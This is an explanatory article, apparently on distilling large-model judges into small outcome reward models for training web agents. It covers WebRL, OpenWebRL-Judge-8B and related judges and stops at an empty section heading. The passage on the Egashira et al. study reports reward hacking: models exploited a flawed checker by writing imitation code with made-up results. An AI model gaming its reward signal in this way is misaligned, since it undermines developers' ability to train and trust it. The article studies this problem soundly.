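# Distilling frontier-model judges into small outcome reward models for web agents

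## What is an outcome reward model, and why do web agents need one?

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a machine learning model that reads the record of an attempt at a task and gives one verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. Developers use ORMs to train web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and reading pages. Web agents learn partly by trial and error, which requires a way to tell success from failure. Websites rarely show whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an online shop records orders, but not whether a visitor bought the right thing. For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly asked a large proprietary model to judge each attempt, and more recently they have trained small models to do this instead.

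### Attempts, verdicts and updates

Each attempt leaves a record called a trajectory or rollout. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) defines it as a sequence in which the agent observes a page, writes out some reasoning and takes an action, repeating these steps until it observes the final page. An observation can be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a compact text version of the page that lists each element's role (such as "link"), text and properties. An outcome reward model takes the user's instruction and the trajectory and returns 0 or 1. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) writes this as r = M(I, τ), where M is the model, I the instruction, τ the trajectory and r the returned value.

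Online reinforcement learning uses these verdicts as rewards in a repeating loop. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version that runs on live websites. The policy (the agent model in training) attempts the same task several times in separate browser sessions. A judge reads each finished trajectory and gives it a reward. The training algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes everything the agent wrote in an above-average attempt more likely and everything in a below-average attempt less likely. The updated policy then makes new attempts. A typical run in this system uses about 43,200 verdicts.

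In one trajectory that Lù and colleagues collected, a model judge mistook a failure for a success. A user asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box from a simulated online shop. The agent finds the right product, a box of Cocoa Puffs, adds it to the cart, and tells the user what it has found, but stops without checking out. The judge nevertheless writes that the agent "successfully identified and purchased the cheapest cereal". In a training run, the agent would have received the reward.

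### People, programs and models as judges

A person looking at the last screenshot would probably have noticed the missing purchase. Researchers measure other evaluation methods against human verdicts, although people disagree too. When a second annotator relabelled part of the *AgentRewardBench* data, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement between pairs of annotators on phone tasks. So a judge that agrees with one person 90% of the time does about as well as a second person would.

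Human reviewers would take too long to judge every trajectory. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human reviews of agent trajectories, annotators needed about 20 minutes per trajectory on tool-use tasks and 30 on data-analysis tasks. They were checking individual errors that a model had flagged, which takes longer than judging whether a shopping task succeeded. But even at five minutes each, 43,200 verdicts would take 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one person's full-time work. Each policy update would also be delayed until its verdicts were ready.

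Rule-based checks are programs that test the agent's answer or the state of the site. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides them for 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites. For tasks that ask a question, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It may require an exact match or only certain words. Where wording varies a lot, it uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, so even a "rule-based" suite can include a language model. For tasks that change something on the site, the check fetches the relevant content through a database query, the site's API or JavaScript, then looks for required keywords. For example, if the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and confirms that it is in the right forum and contains the right phrase. A check of this kind would have caught the cereal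 failure, because the shop's records would show no order.

Such a program costs almost nothing to run, but writing one takes skilled work. For *WebArena*, three researchers proficient in JavaScript wrote the programs, and two annotators worked out each reference answer, with a third to settle disagreements. Every new task needs its own check, so the roughly 2,200 tasks that Yang and colleagues trained on would have required nearly three times as many checks as *WebArena* has. A developer who generates thousands of tasks with a language model has no such programs for them.

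Checking whether an agent succeeded is harder on live websites, because a trainer cannot query the site's database and has to rely on what the browser shows, which changes over time. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The benchmark AssistantBench avoids this problem by keeping only questions whose answers never change, but this excludes questions such as which cereal is cheapest today, and tasks that require the agent to do something rather than report an answer.

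Rule-based checks also reject good work. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but fails because the check accepts only the park's name. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 trajectories that scripted checks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. On *WebArena*, 5 of the 23 attempts reviewed had actually succeeded. On AssistantBench, 5 of 23 tasks were impossible to complete, for reasons such as a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA wall. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 on WorkArena, whose checks read records in a business software platform. These samples are small, and because the audit covered only attempts marked as failures, it doesn't show how often the checks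 pass bad ones. Still, the pattern makes sense, since checks are most reliable where they can read the underlying records.

A model judge can assess new tasks using a single prompt, so the developer doesn't have to write a program for each one. In *Weblica* (2026), a set of training environments for web agents, GPT-4o receives the task description, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. However, each verdict costs money and takes time, and model judges tend to be too generous. Lù and colleagues found that judges readily accept an agent's own account of events. In one case, an agent opened the second product in the first row of a page but wrote that it was in the second row, and the judge accepted the claim. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies mostly about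 mathematics and code, also found that model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, whereas programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, with exceptions on both sides.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge reads 100 trajectories whose true outcomes are known. The counts here are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
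| Attempt failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed attempts that the judge accepts are false positives, and the cereal trajectory would be one of them. The 4 successes that it rejects are false negatives. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded (36 of 48, or 75%). Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts (36 of 40, or 90%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%. Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that are right (84 of 100).

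Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. If the same judge, which accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, scores a weaker agent that succeeds only 10 times in 100, it accepts 9 successes and 18 failures. Precision drops from 75% to 33%, while agreement drops only from 84% to 81%. A judge that rejected everything would reach 90% agreement on this agent but be useless for training. An agreement figure therefore means little without the success rate of the agents being judged. It also depends on the reference used, since some studies compare judges with people and others with rule-based checks or other models.

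### Why the two kinds of error do different harm

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the average reward in a simple case. If p is the agent's true success rate, ρ is the share of successes that the judge accepts (its recall) and α is the share of failures that it accepts, the average reward is α + (ρ − α)p. The first term, α, does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent's incentive to succeed is proportional to ρ − α. If the judge accepts failures as often as successes, the agent can learn nothing from the reward. The paper concludes that once recall is adequate, giving up a little of it is worthwhile if doing so removes a larger number of false positives.

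False positives are usually worse than false negatives because they reward the wrong behavior, even though this formula treats one point of lost recall and one extra point of accepted failures as equally damaging. Suppose that in eight attempts at the cereal task, two buy the box, three stop at the cart and three get lost. With correct verdicts, the two purchases each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If the judge mistakes a full cart for a purchase, the purchases and the attempts that stop at the cart all get +0.77. The update then encourages stopping at the cart as much as buying, and stopping at the cart is easier. The next round will probably contain more of these attempts, and the judge will accept them too.

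Now suppose the judge errs the other way and rejects one of the two purchases. The accepted one gets +2.65 and the rejected one −0.38, so on balance the update still favors buying. If the judge rejects both, all eight attempts have the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues discard such groups. These errors waste training effort, but they don't push the agent toward the wrong behavior.

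*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference by planting errors in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as good as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were only close, the false positive rate climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to near zero. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors without truly succeeding more often. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. Shopping differs greatly from adding decimals, but reward hacking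 requires only an error that the policy can learn to trigger, and "stop at the cart" looks easy to learn. Random errors are less dangerous. Gupta and Joshi find that they mostly slow learning, though in some setups they also lower the final result.

Outside training, false negatives can instead be more harmful than false positives. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a judge to decide whether an agent should retry a task, and false negatives seemed to hurt more there. An agent told to redo a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time, whereas after a false positive it only lost the chance to retry.

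### One verdict per attempt

A judge can also score each step. Pan and colleagues define both versions. When the judge scores a whole attempt, the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. When it scores single steps, it classifies each action as completing the task, making progress, or not helping. Step scores carry more information. With a single verdict, an agent that visits four irrelevant pages before buying the cereal gets the same credit for those visits as for the purchase. But scoring steps takes one query per step, and someone has to decide what counts as progress. Models trained to score steps are called process reward models, and they are a separate line of research from outcome reward models.

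### From prompted judges to trained ones

Pan and colleagues were among the first to study model judges for digital agents in detail. They tried two designs, neither of which trained a model to give verdicts. In one, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged from the final screenshot, the instruction and the list of actions. In the other, a smaller model described the screenshot and a text-only model judged from the description. GPT-4V agreed with *WebArena*'s own checks 80.6% of the time. The two-part design agreed 82.1% of the time with GPT-4 as the text-only judge, and 74.4% with the open model Mixtral. Qwen-VL-chat, a small open model prompted to judge on its own, agreed only 68.0% of the time. Fine-tuning an agent on the steps that a judge had approved raised its score on iPhone tasks from 8 to 14 out of 52, so these judges were already good enough to be useful.

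Small models did poorly in that comparison, and the obvious remedy was to train them as judges. In distillation, a large model (the teacher judge) reads trajectories and gives a verdict on each, often with a written reason. A small model learns to predict those verdicts from the same trajectories, then replaces the teacher in the training loop. Yang and colleagues did this with 12,500 trajectories, GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a student of 8 billion parameters. The developer pays for one batch of teacher labels instead of for every verdict in every later run. However, the procedure doesn't check whether the teacher's verdicts are correct. If the teacher mistakes a full cart for a purchase, it labels the trajectory a success, and the small model learns to make the same mistake.

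Labels can come from a teacher model's verdicts, from people, or from rule-based checks where someone has already written them. The best-known early trained judge for web agents, from the 2024 system WebRL, was trained on labels from rule-based checks, so it is an outcome reward model but not a distilled one.

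## How did WebRL build its reward model, and who supplied the labels?

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, describes a way to train open-weight language models as web agents. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wanted their agent to practice on thousands of tasks that nobody had written checks for. They therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the agent's attempts, using the verdicts of existing rule-based checks as labels. GPT-4o writes and filters tasks in WebRL but does not grade attempts, so the reward model is not a distilled judge.

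### Why WebRL needed a reward model

WebRL trains its agents on WebArena's self-hosted websites. WebArena's own tasks are meant for testing, and the training set for these sites had only about 1,000 instructions with example solutions, which Qi and colleagues considered far too few. Training on a fixed list of tasks is also inefficient, because an agent that fails a task every time never earns a reward and has little to learn from.

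WebRL produces new tasks in eight phases. In each phase, GPT-4o writes tasks similar to ones the agent has failed. The prompt instructs it to reuse the names of places, users and products in the examples, so that the new tasks don't involve, for example, a product the shop doesn't sell. A separate model, the critic, then estimates the agent's chance of success from the starting page, and WebRL keeps only tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75. Finally, GPT-4o removes tasks that the sites cannot support, such as finding the weather on the map site. This leaves 500 new tasks per phase, or 4,000 in total.

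None of these tasks has a rule-based check. GPT-4o can write a task that asks for the total value of a customer's canceled orders, but it doesn't supply the correct total or a program that finds it. The researchers' group at Tsinghua, THUDM, published the code as *WebRL* (2024). Its template for a new task has "N/A" in place of a reference answer, and a later script has an option to label each trajectory with the reward model.

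### How the model turns a trajectory into a reward

The reward model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the models that WebRL trains as agents. Its input is the user's instruction, the agent's actions, and the HTML of the final page. A short prompt introduces the model as an expert in evaluating web agents and asks whether the agent succeeded. The wording closely follows Pan and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4V, but their prompt also explains what counts as success for different kinds of task. For example, an answer to a question must contain the information the user wanted. WebRL's prompt has no such guidance, so its reward model has to learn the criteria from training labels.

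Qi and colleagues left out the earlier pages because HTML is long and the model can read only a limited amount of text. They capped each training example at 16,384 tokens. Pan and colleagues had also used only the final page in most of their experiments, after finding in early trials that adding earlier pages didn't help.

Leaving out earlier pages can hide evidence. Suppose a user asks which of two jackets is cheaper, and the agent opens one product page, then the other, and answers. The reward model receives only the second page, so its only source for the first price is any notes the agent wrote in the action history. If the agent misquoted that price, the reward model can't detect the error.

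To reach a verdict, WebRL compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "YES" and "NO" as its output:

r = 1 if P(YES) > P(NO), and r = 0 otherwise.

The reward is 1 whether the model assigns 55% to "YES" and 40% to "NO", or 99% and 1%. Qi and colleagues don't report trying a stricter rule, such as requiring 80% for "YES", which would reject more good attempts but accept fewer bad ones. Unlike Pan and colleagues' judges, the model gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first.

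### Where the labels came from

The training data started with WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built in *VisualAgentBench*. It has 165 test tasks and 1,186 training samples. To make the training samples, five of the researchers wrote about 40 task templates with blanks for details such as product names, and scripts to carry out each type of task in the browser. They filled in the blanks, used language models to rephrase the instructions, and ran the scripts to record correct solutions. Each sample contains an instruction, a recorded trajectory and a reward function, which is a rule-based check for that task.

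The recorded trajectories are all correct solutions, but a judge also needs failures in its training data. Qi and colleagues rewrote the instructions to create more tasks, then collected their baseline agents' attempts at them. According to an earlier version of the paper, they also changed details such as place and product names and adjusted the reward functions to match. Together with the original 1,186 samples, this gave 12,200 training samples, about 90% of them attempts by agents.

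Qi and colleagues labelled these trajectories with the reward functions rather than asking GPT-4 or human graders to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. However, a few labels may have come from checks that use GPT-4 to compare an agent's answer with a reference answer. This is much easier than working out from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, as a teacher judge must do.

Qi and colleagues trained the reward model for four passes through the data in batches of 128, or only about 380 updates. The learning rate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first tenth of training, then decayed on a cosine schedule.

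WebRL's reward model is close in size to the distilled judge that Yang and colleagues built two years later. They differ mainly in where their labels came from. A reward function would have labelled the unfinished cereal purchase a failure, but a teacher judge that relied on the agent's account would have labelled it a success, and the student would have been trained on that error.

The reward model can't query the site's database as a reward function can, so it has to predict the function's verdict from the action history and the final page. If it learns to do this well, it can judge tasks for which nobody has written a reward function, at least on the five websites its training data covers.

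The reward model can also learn the faults of the programs that labeled its training data. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed attempts at the test tasks by hand and found that the checks had rejected some successful ones, lowering measured success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. If the checks on the training tasks were similarly strict, the reward model has learned to reject some successful attempts too.

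### What the reward model does during training

In WebRL, the agent first learns to imitate the 1,186 recorded solutions. It then attempts the same tasks on its own, and rule-based reward functions sort its attempts into successes and failures. The recorded solutions go into a replay buffer, which stores successful trajectories for later training. The instructions the agent failed go into a separate list.

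The reward model takes over once the agent moves on to new tasks. Each of the eight phases then has the same steps:

1. GPT-4o writes tasks based on the list of failures, and WebRL filters them until it has 500.
2. The agent attempts the tasks.
3. The reward model gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
4. The agent and the critic train on these attempts, along with up to twice as much data from the replay buffer.
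5. Attempts that the reward model accepted go into the replay buffer, and the instructions for those it rejected go onto the list of failures.

Although the reward model acts only in step 3, its mistakes can affect all the other steps. A false positive enters the replay buffer as a success, so the agent may train on it again in later phases. A false negative adds a task the agent can already do to the list of failures, and GPT-4o may then write more tasks like it. The critic also learns from the reward model's labels, and WebRL uses the critic's estimates to choose which new tasks to keep.

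The critic helps to turn a single verdict into feedback on individual actions. If V is the critic's estimate of the chance of success before an action, V′ is its estimate afterwards and r is the verdict on the whole attempt, the advantage of an action before the last one is roughly

A = ½(V′ − V) + ½(r − V).

This leaves out a discount that WebRL applies to later rewards. Suppose a click raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5. If the reward model accepts the attempt, the click's advantage is 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. If the reward model rejects the attempt, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat it. Wrongly rejecting an attempt can therefore discourage a click that the correct verdict would have encouraged. WebRL also penalizes the agent for moving too far from its version in the previous phase. Qi and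 colleagues added this penalty to stop the agent from forgetting old skills, but it should also limit the damage from one batch of wrong verdicts.

The reward model stays fixed over all eight phases. By the end, it is judging an agent that behaves differently from the ones whose attempts it was trained on, and this distribution shift could make it less accurate. The earlier version of the paper lists some of WebRL's own attempts among the training data, which would have reduced this shift, but the conference version mentions only the baselines' attempts. Qi and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy for each phase.

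### How much the agent improved

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 8 of the 165 WebArena-Lite test tasks (4.8%). After WebRL it completed 70 (42.4%). GPT-4-Turbo completed 17.6% with a simple prompt. Rule-based checks scored the test, so the reward model's errors could not inflate these results directly, and an agent that had only learned to fool the reward model would not have improved this much.

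However, the reward model doesn't account for the whole improvement. Imitating the recorded solutions had already brought the agent to 20.6% before the reward model was used. The remaining 21.8 points came from the phases in which the reward model supplied the rewards, but those phases also introduced new tasks, the critic, the replay buffer and the penalty on large changes.

Qi and colleagues tested several of these parts by removing or changing them. For example, the agent did much worse without newly generated tasks, and it improved more slowly and less steadily when the replay buffer included failed attempts. None of these experiments replaced the reward model with another judge, so they can't show how much of the gain depended on the reward model.

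The comparison with other training methods doesn't settle this either. DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 30.3% with the same starting model. Qi and colleagues trained it on the tasks from WebRL's first phase. Those tasks had no rule-based checks, so DigiRL presumably used the same reward model as WebRL. If so, WebRL's 12-point lead over DigiRL must come from something other than the reward model, such as its changing supply of tasks.

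The results on other models suggest that a small judge can train a larger agent. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 23.0% after imitation to 49.1% after WebRL. The code repository lists only one reward model, with 8 billion parameters, so that model probably also judged the 70B agent, which is almost nine times its size.

*WebAgent-R1* (2025), the closest comparison without a trained judge, trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from rule-based checks and raised its score on WebArena-Lite from 8.5% to 44.8%. So a reward model was not necessary to reach this score on these websites, provided that every training task had a check. WebRL scored 2.4 points lower, but this difference can't be attributed to its reward model because the two methods also used different tasks and training algorithms.

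*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) tested WebRL's released 8B agent in its own setup and measured 38.8%, or 64 of 165 tasks. That is six fewer than WebRL reported, a small difference for a test of this size. The paper also applied WebRL's recipe to another model, Gemma-3 12B, and reached 35.1%.

### How accurate the reward model was

Qi and colleagues tested the reward model on two sets of trajectories. It agreed with the rule-based checks 80.8% of the time on the WebArena-Lite test set, and with human labels 79.4% of the time on 100 of the agents' attempts. Three judges based on GPT-4 scored about 70% to 73%. Two used Pan and colleagues' designs, one with GPT-4V and one with GPT-4, and the third prompted GPT-4 directly.

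The test set favors the reward model because the model was trained on the same kind of label. When a check wrongly rejects a full-sentence answer, as in the national park example, a GPT-4 judge that accepts the answer is scored as wrong. The reward model may have learned to predict such rejections from similar ones in training, in which case it would be scored as correct for repeating the check's mistake.

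The hand labels remove this advantage, and the reward model's score falls by only 1.4 points. This is better evidence that it can recognize success, but 100 trajectories are too few to measure its accuracy closely. The standard error is

√(0.794 × 0.206 / 100) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 71% to 87%, and the best GPT-4 judge falls inside it. (The sample can't have been exactly 100 trajectories with one verdict each, since no whole number out of 100 gives 79.4%. But 81 out of 102 would, and the interval would be almost the same.)

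All the judges presumably read the same trajectories, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests. It depends on the trajectories where one judge was right and the other wrong. Suppose there were 20 of these, and the reward model was right on 13 and the best GPT-4 judge on 7. That would produce the observed gap of about six points, but two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The reward model was probably at least as good as the GPT-4 judges on these websites, but the hand-labelled test can't establish that it was better.

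Accuracy also depends on how often the agents succeed. Pan and colleagues' two designs scored a little over 80% in their original test, but the agent in that test completed only about 15% of its tasks, so a judge that labeled every attempt a failure would have scored about 85%. In WebRL's comparison, the same designs scored roughly ten points lower, perhaps because the trajectories included more successes and were harder to judge.

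Qi and colleagues don't report which agent produced their test trajectories or how many succeeded. If the trajectories came from the agent trained only by imitation, which had a 20.6% success rate, a judge that always answered "NO" would score 79.4%, exactly matching the reward model. If they came from the final agent, the same judge would score only 57.6%, and the reward model's accuracy would be much more impressive. The GPT-4 judges' lower scores suggest a more balanced sample but don't prove it.

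The paper doesn't give precision or recall either, so it isn't clear how many failures ended up in the replay buffer. If the reward model accepted 80% of successes and 20% of failures, half of the new "successes" in the buffer would actually be failures when the agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks, and 27% would be when it succeeds on 40%. The real errors may have been less harmful, and the agent still roughly doubled the score it had reached through imitation.

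These results are from 2024, when GPT-4 and GPT-4V were reasonable choices for a proprietary judge. Much stronger models are available now, and an 8B model that matched GPT-4 might do considerably worse than them.

### What happened to the released model

The reward model, THUDM's *webrl-orm-llama-3.1-8b* (2024), has been publicly available on Hugging Face since December 9, 2024. THUDM released it without a model card, which normally explains how a model was made and how to use it. At one point, the site showed 19 downloads in the previous month.

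Later researchers seem to have been more interested in WebRL's agents and training method than in its judge. For example, *DynaWeb* (2026), which proposes a different way to train web agents, used the WebRL framework as a baseline. In that baseline, a trained outcome reward model scored the agent's past attempts, and the agent then learned from this stored data. The agent completed 26.7% of WebArena tasks, but the experiment didn't test the reward model separately. THUDM also reports that the developers of AutoGLM, a series of agents for phones and web browsers, adopted WebRL's technique.

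## How is a large judge's verdict taught to a small model?

A small judge learns from its teacher by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so most of the design work goes into choosing what the judge reads and writes. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B (Yang et al., June 2026) is a useful example because its paper gives the full prompt and the rules that turn the judge's text into a reward.

### What the judge reads

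OpenWebRL-Judge-8B reads the user's instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. After each action, the history includes a short message from the browser software, which compares the page before and after. For a click, the message shows which element the agent clicked and whether the browser opened a new page. If a field's text differs from what the agent typed, the message shows the field's actual value.

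An attempt can last 30 steps, so these messages are often the judge's only evidence about earlier pages. The agent doesn't write them, which makes them more trustworthy than its own account. But they include little about what was on a page. A message recording that the agent opened a product page, for example, won't usually include the price.

Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to trust the screenshots over the action history and the final answer. If a task has several parts, the agent must complete all of them. The judge writes its reasoning first, then SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS.

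In one example, a user asks for the closest dentist to zip code 98011 with a five-star rating. The agent searches a health website for dentists, filters for five stars and names a dentist "0.2 miles away". But the website was searching around Quincy, Washington, and the dentist's address has the zip code 98848. In its reasoning, the agent had assumed that Quincy was in the 98011 area. The action history in the judge's input leaves out this reasoning. The judge sees in the screenshots that the search location never changed and writes NOT SUCCESS.

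Unlike the programs that labeled WebRL's training data, GPT-4.1 has no extra evidence to pass on as the teacher, because it and the student both judge from three screenshots. If the screenshots don't include the page that shows whether the task succeeded, GPT-4.1 may have to guess, and the student learns to make the same guess.

### Training data and settings

Yang and colleagues trained the student on 12,500 attempts on live websites, less than a quarter of the roughly 54,000 that one of their main training runs produces. They describe these attempts as diverse but don't report which agents made them or which tasks they were for. This matters because a judge trained mostly on a weak agent's attempts may have had few examples of the subtler failures that a better agent produces later in training.

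The paper doesn't give the judge's training settings or name its base model. One guess is Qwen3-VL-8B, because the agents come from the same model family and the paper uses the untrained version as a comparison judge.

A similar project published its full settings. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter judge for agents that operate browsers, desktop programs and phones. According to the model card (ZJUSCL, *SeekJudge 9B*), the developers started from Qwen3.5-9B and updated its language layers, but not the vision encoder that processes screenshots. They made two passes through 45,416 examples, in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Training took 41 hours on one machine with eight workstation GPUs, which is within reach of many university labs.

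### Learning a verdict or learning the reasons

The simplest training target is a single word. If x is everything the judge reads and y is the teacher's verdict, YES or NO, the loss for one trajectory is

L = −log P(y | x),

where P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's verdict. If the teacher's verdict is YES and the student gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the student gives it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average loss. The reward model that Qi and colleagues built for WebRL gives this kind of one-word answer, although its labels didn't come from a teacher model.

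Yang and colleagues instead train their student to write the teacher's reasoning followed by its verdict. If the teacher's text consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the usual loss is

L = −[log P(w₁ | x) + log P(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)].

This is the loss that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models on written answers. It gives no special weight to the verdict, which is only the last few tokens. In the dentist example, the reasoning is about 140 words long. A few of those words determine the verdict, such as the remark that the search location was still Quincy, while many others only reflect how the teacher tends to write. The student can therefore lower its loss considerably by imitating the teacher's style, without becoming a better judge.

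ZJUSCL reports a final training loss of 0.246 per token for SeekJudge, which means the student gave the teacher's next token a geometric average probability of about 78%. The loss doesn't measure how often the two would reach the same verdict.

Still, there are good reasons to train on the reasoning. A one-word label doesn't identify what went wrong in a failed attempt, so the student may learn a shortcut. Xue and colleagues found that three of the six agents they tested took nearly twice as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded, so a student trained only on verdicts could do fairly well by rejecting long attempts. If it also has to predict the sentence about Quincy, it is more likely to learn to read the location on the page. Writing the reasoning also lets the student work through the evidence before it gives a verdict.

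However, a student can write convincing reasons that don't match the screenshots. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues compare the two losses on the same data, so it isn't clear how much the reasoning helped.

Reasoning also makes each verdict slower. A one-word judge produces one token, whereas one that writes out its reasoning might produce 200, one after another. Both have to process the same screenshots and history first, so the second judge doesn't take 200 times as long. The delay probably matters little for web agents, since Yang and colleagues allow up to ten minutes for each attempt in the browser.

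### Getting a score from the judge

A developer who is worried about false positives may want the judge to accept only attempts that it is confident about. This is easy with a one-word judge. Its score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

and the developer can raise the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.8.

It is harder with a judge that writes its reasoning first. Once the student has written that the agent searched in the wrong place, it will give NOT SUCCESS a probability close to 1, even if it could easily have written something else. To measure its uncertainty, the developer has to average over the different explanations z that it might have written:

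P(SUCCESS | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(SUCCESS | x, z).

In practice, estimating the score requires the judge to write several explanations. If six of eight end in SUCCESS, the score is about 0.75. Yang and colleagues instead use a single yes-or-no verdict.

Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by training their student to write seven ratings from 0 to 100 for each trajectory, including ratings of how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small regression model combines the ratings into one score, and a threshold on that score gives the verdict.

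They also use this score in the reward for reinforcement learning, along with an average of ratings for individual steps. Suppose every attempt at the cereal task from earlier fails, but some get as far as the cart. With yes-or-no verdicts, every attempt gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. With graded scores, the attempts that reached the cart can get a higher reward than those that got lost. But errors in the scores now affect training even when the judge correctly recognizes every failure.

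### From the judge's text to a reward

Yang and colleagues check each attempt against several rules before they call the judge. Each response must close its reasoning with the right tag and contain an action the software can parse. The agent must also end the attempt itself and give a final answer. An attempt that breaks a rule, for example by running out of steps, fails automatically. These rules probably explain why a run with about 54,000 attempts needs only about 43,200 verdicts.

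| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ends because of repeated format errors | −1 |
| Breaks the required format in some other way | 0 |
| Runs out of steps or gives no final answer | 0 |
| Judge writes NOT SUCCESS, or its verdict is unreadable | 0 |
| Judge writes SUCCESS and the format is correct | 1 |
| Judge times out | Can be left out of the update |

A short program, the parser, reads the judge's verdict. It looks for "NOT SUCCESS" before "SUCCESS", because the first phrase contains the second and the opposite order would turn every rejection into a success. If the parser finds neither phrase, it treats the attempt as a failure, which can produce false negatives.

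The penalty for format errors also changes how the agent learns from other attempts in the same group. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds and the other four fail without format errors. The success has an advantage of +2 and each failure has −0.5. If one of the failures instead ends in repeated format errors, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, with an average of 0. The success then has an advantage of +1.58, the attempt with format errors has −1.58, and the other three failures have 0. The update no longer discourages those three failures, even though the judge correctly rejected them. This should matter less as training continues and the agent makes fewer format errors.

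Timeouts need different treatment because they provide no information about the agent. If a timeout counted as a failure, the agent could learn to avoid a method that had worked, just because a server was slow. When an attempt times out or the browser infrastructure fails, Yang and colleagues can instead remove the attempt from the update by setting its contribution to the loss to zero.

The distilled judge replaces GPT-4.1 at only one point in this process, so a developer can switch between them without changing the other rules.

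### WebJudge-7B learned to select screenshots

WebJudge-7B, which Xue and colleagues released in 2025, sounds like an earlier judge of the same kind, but it learned a different task. It is part of a larger system called WebJudge, which has three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements the agent must meet. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
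2. A model looks at each screenshot separately, summarizes it and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The system keeps the screenshots that reach a chosen threshold.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The second stage needs one call per screenshot, so an attempt with 100 screenshots takes 102 calls in total, which is expensive with a proprietary model. Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B to take over this stage. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on screenshot summaries and ratings from four larger models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The screenshots came from three agents' attempts, and they kept three other agents for testing.

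A larger model, such as GPT-4o or o4-mini, still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so judging the 100-screenshot attempt now needs only two calls to the larger model. WebJudge-7B's training data contained no verdicts on whole trajectories, so although the model is distilled, it isn't a distilled judge or an outcome reward model in the sense used here.

The example prompt on the model card, osunlp's *WebJudge*, confirms this. It includes the task, its key points and a single screenshot, but no action history. The model wasn't trained to work as a complete judge, so a poor result when later researchers use it that way doesn't count against the three-stage system. This can make published scores hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues include WebJudge-7B in the comparison on their own test set, but they don't say whether a larger model gave the final verdicts. On a second test, they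 copy its results from Xue and colleagues, who used the full system.

### Teaching the whole procedure

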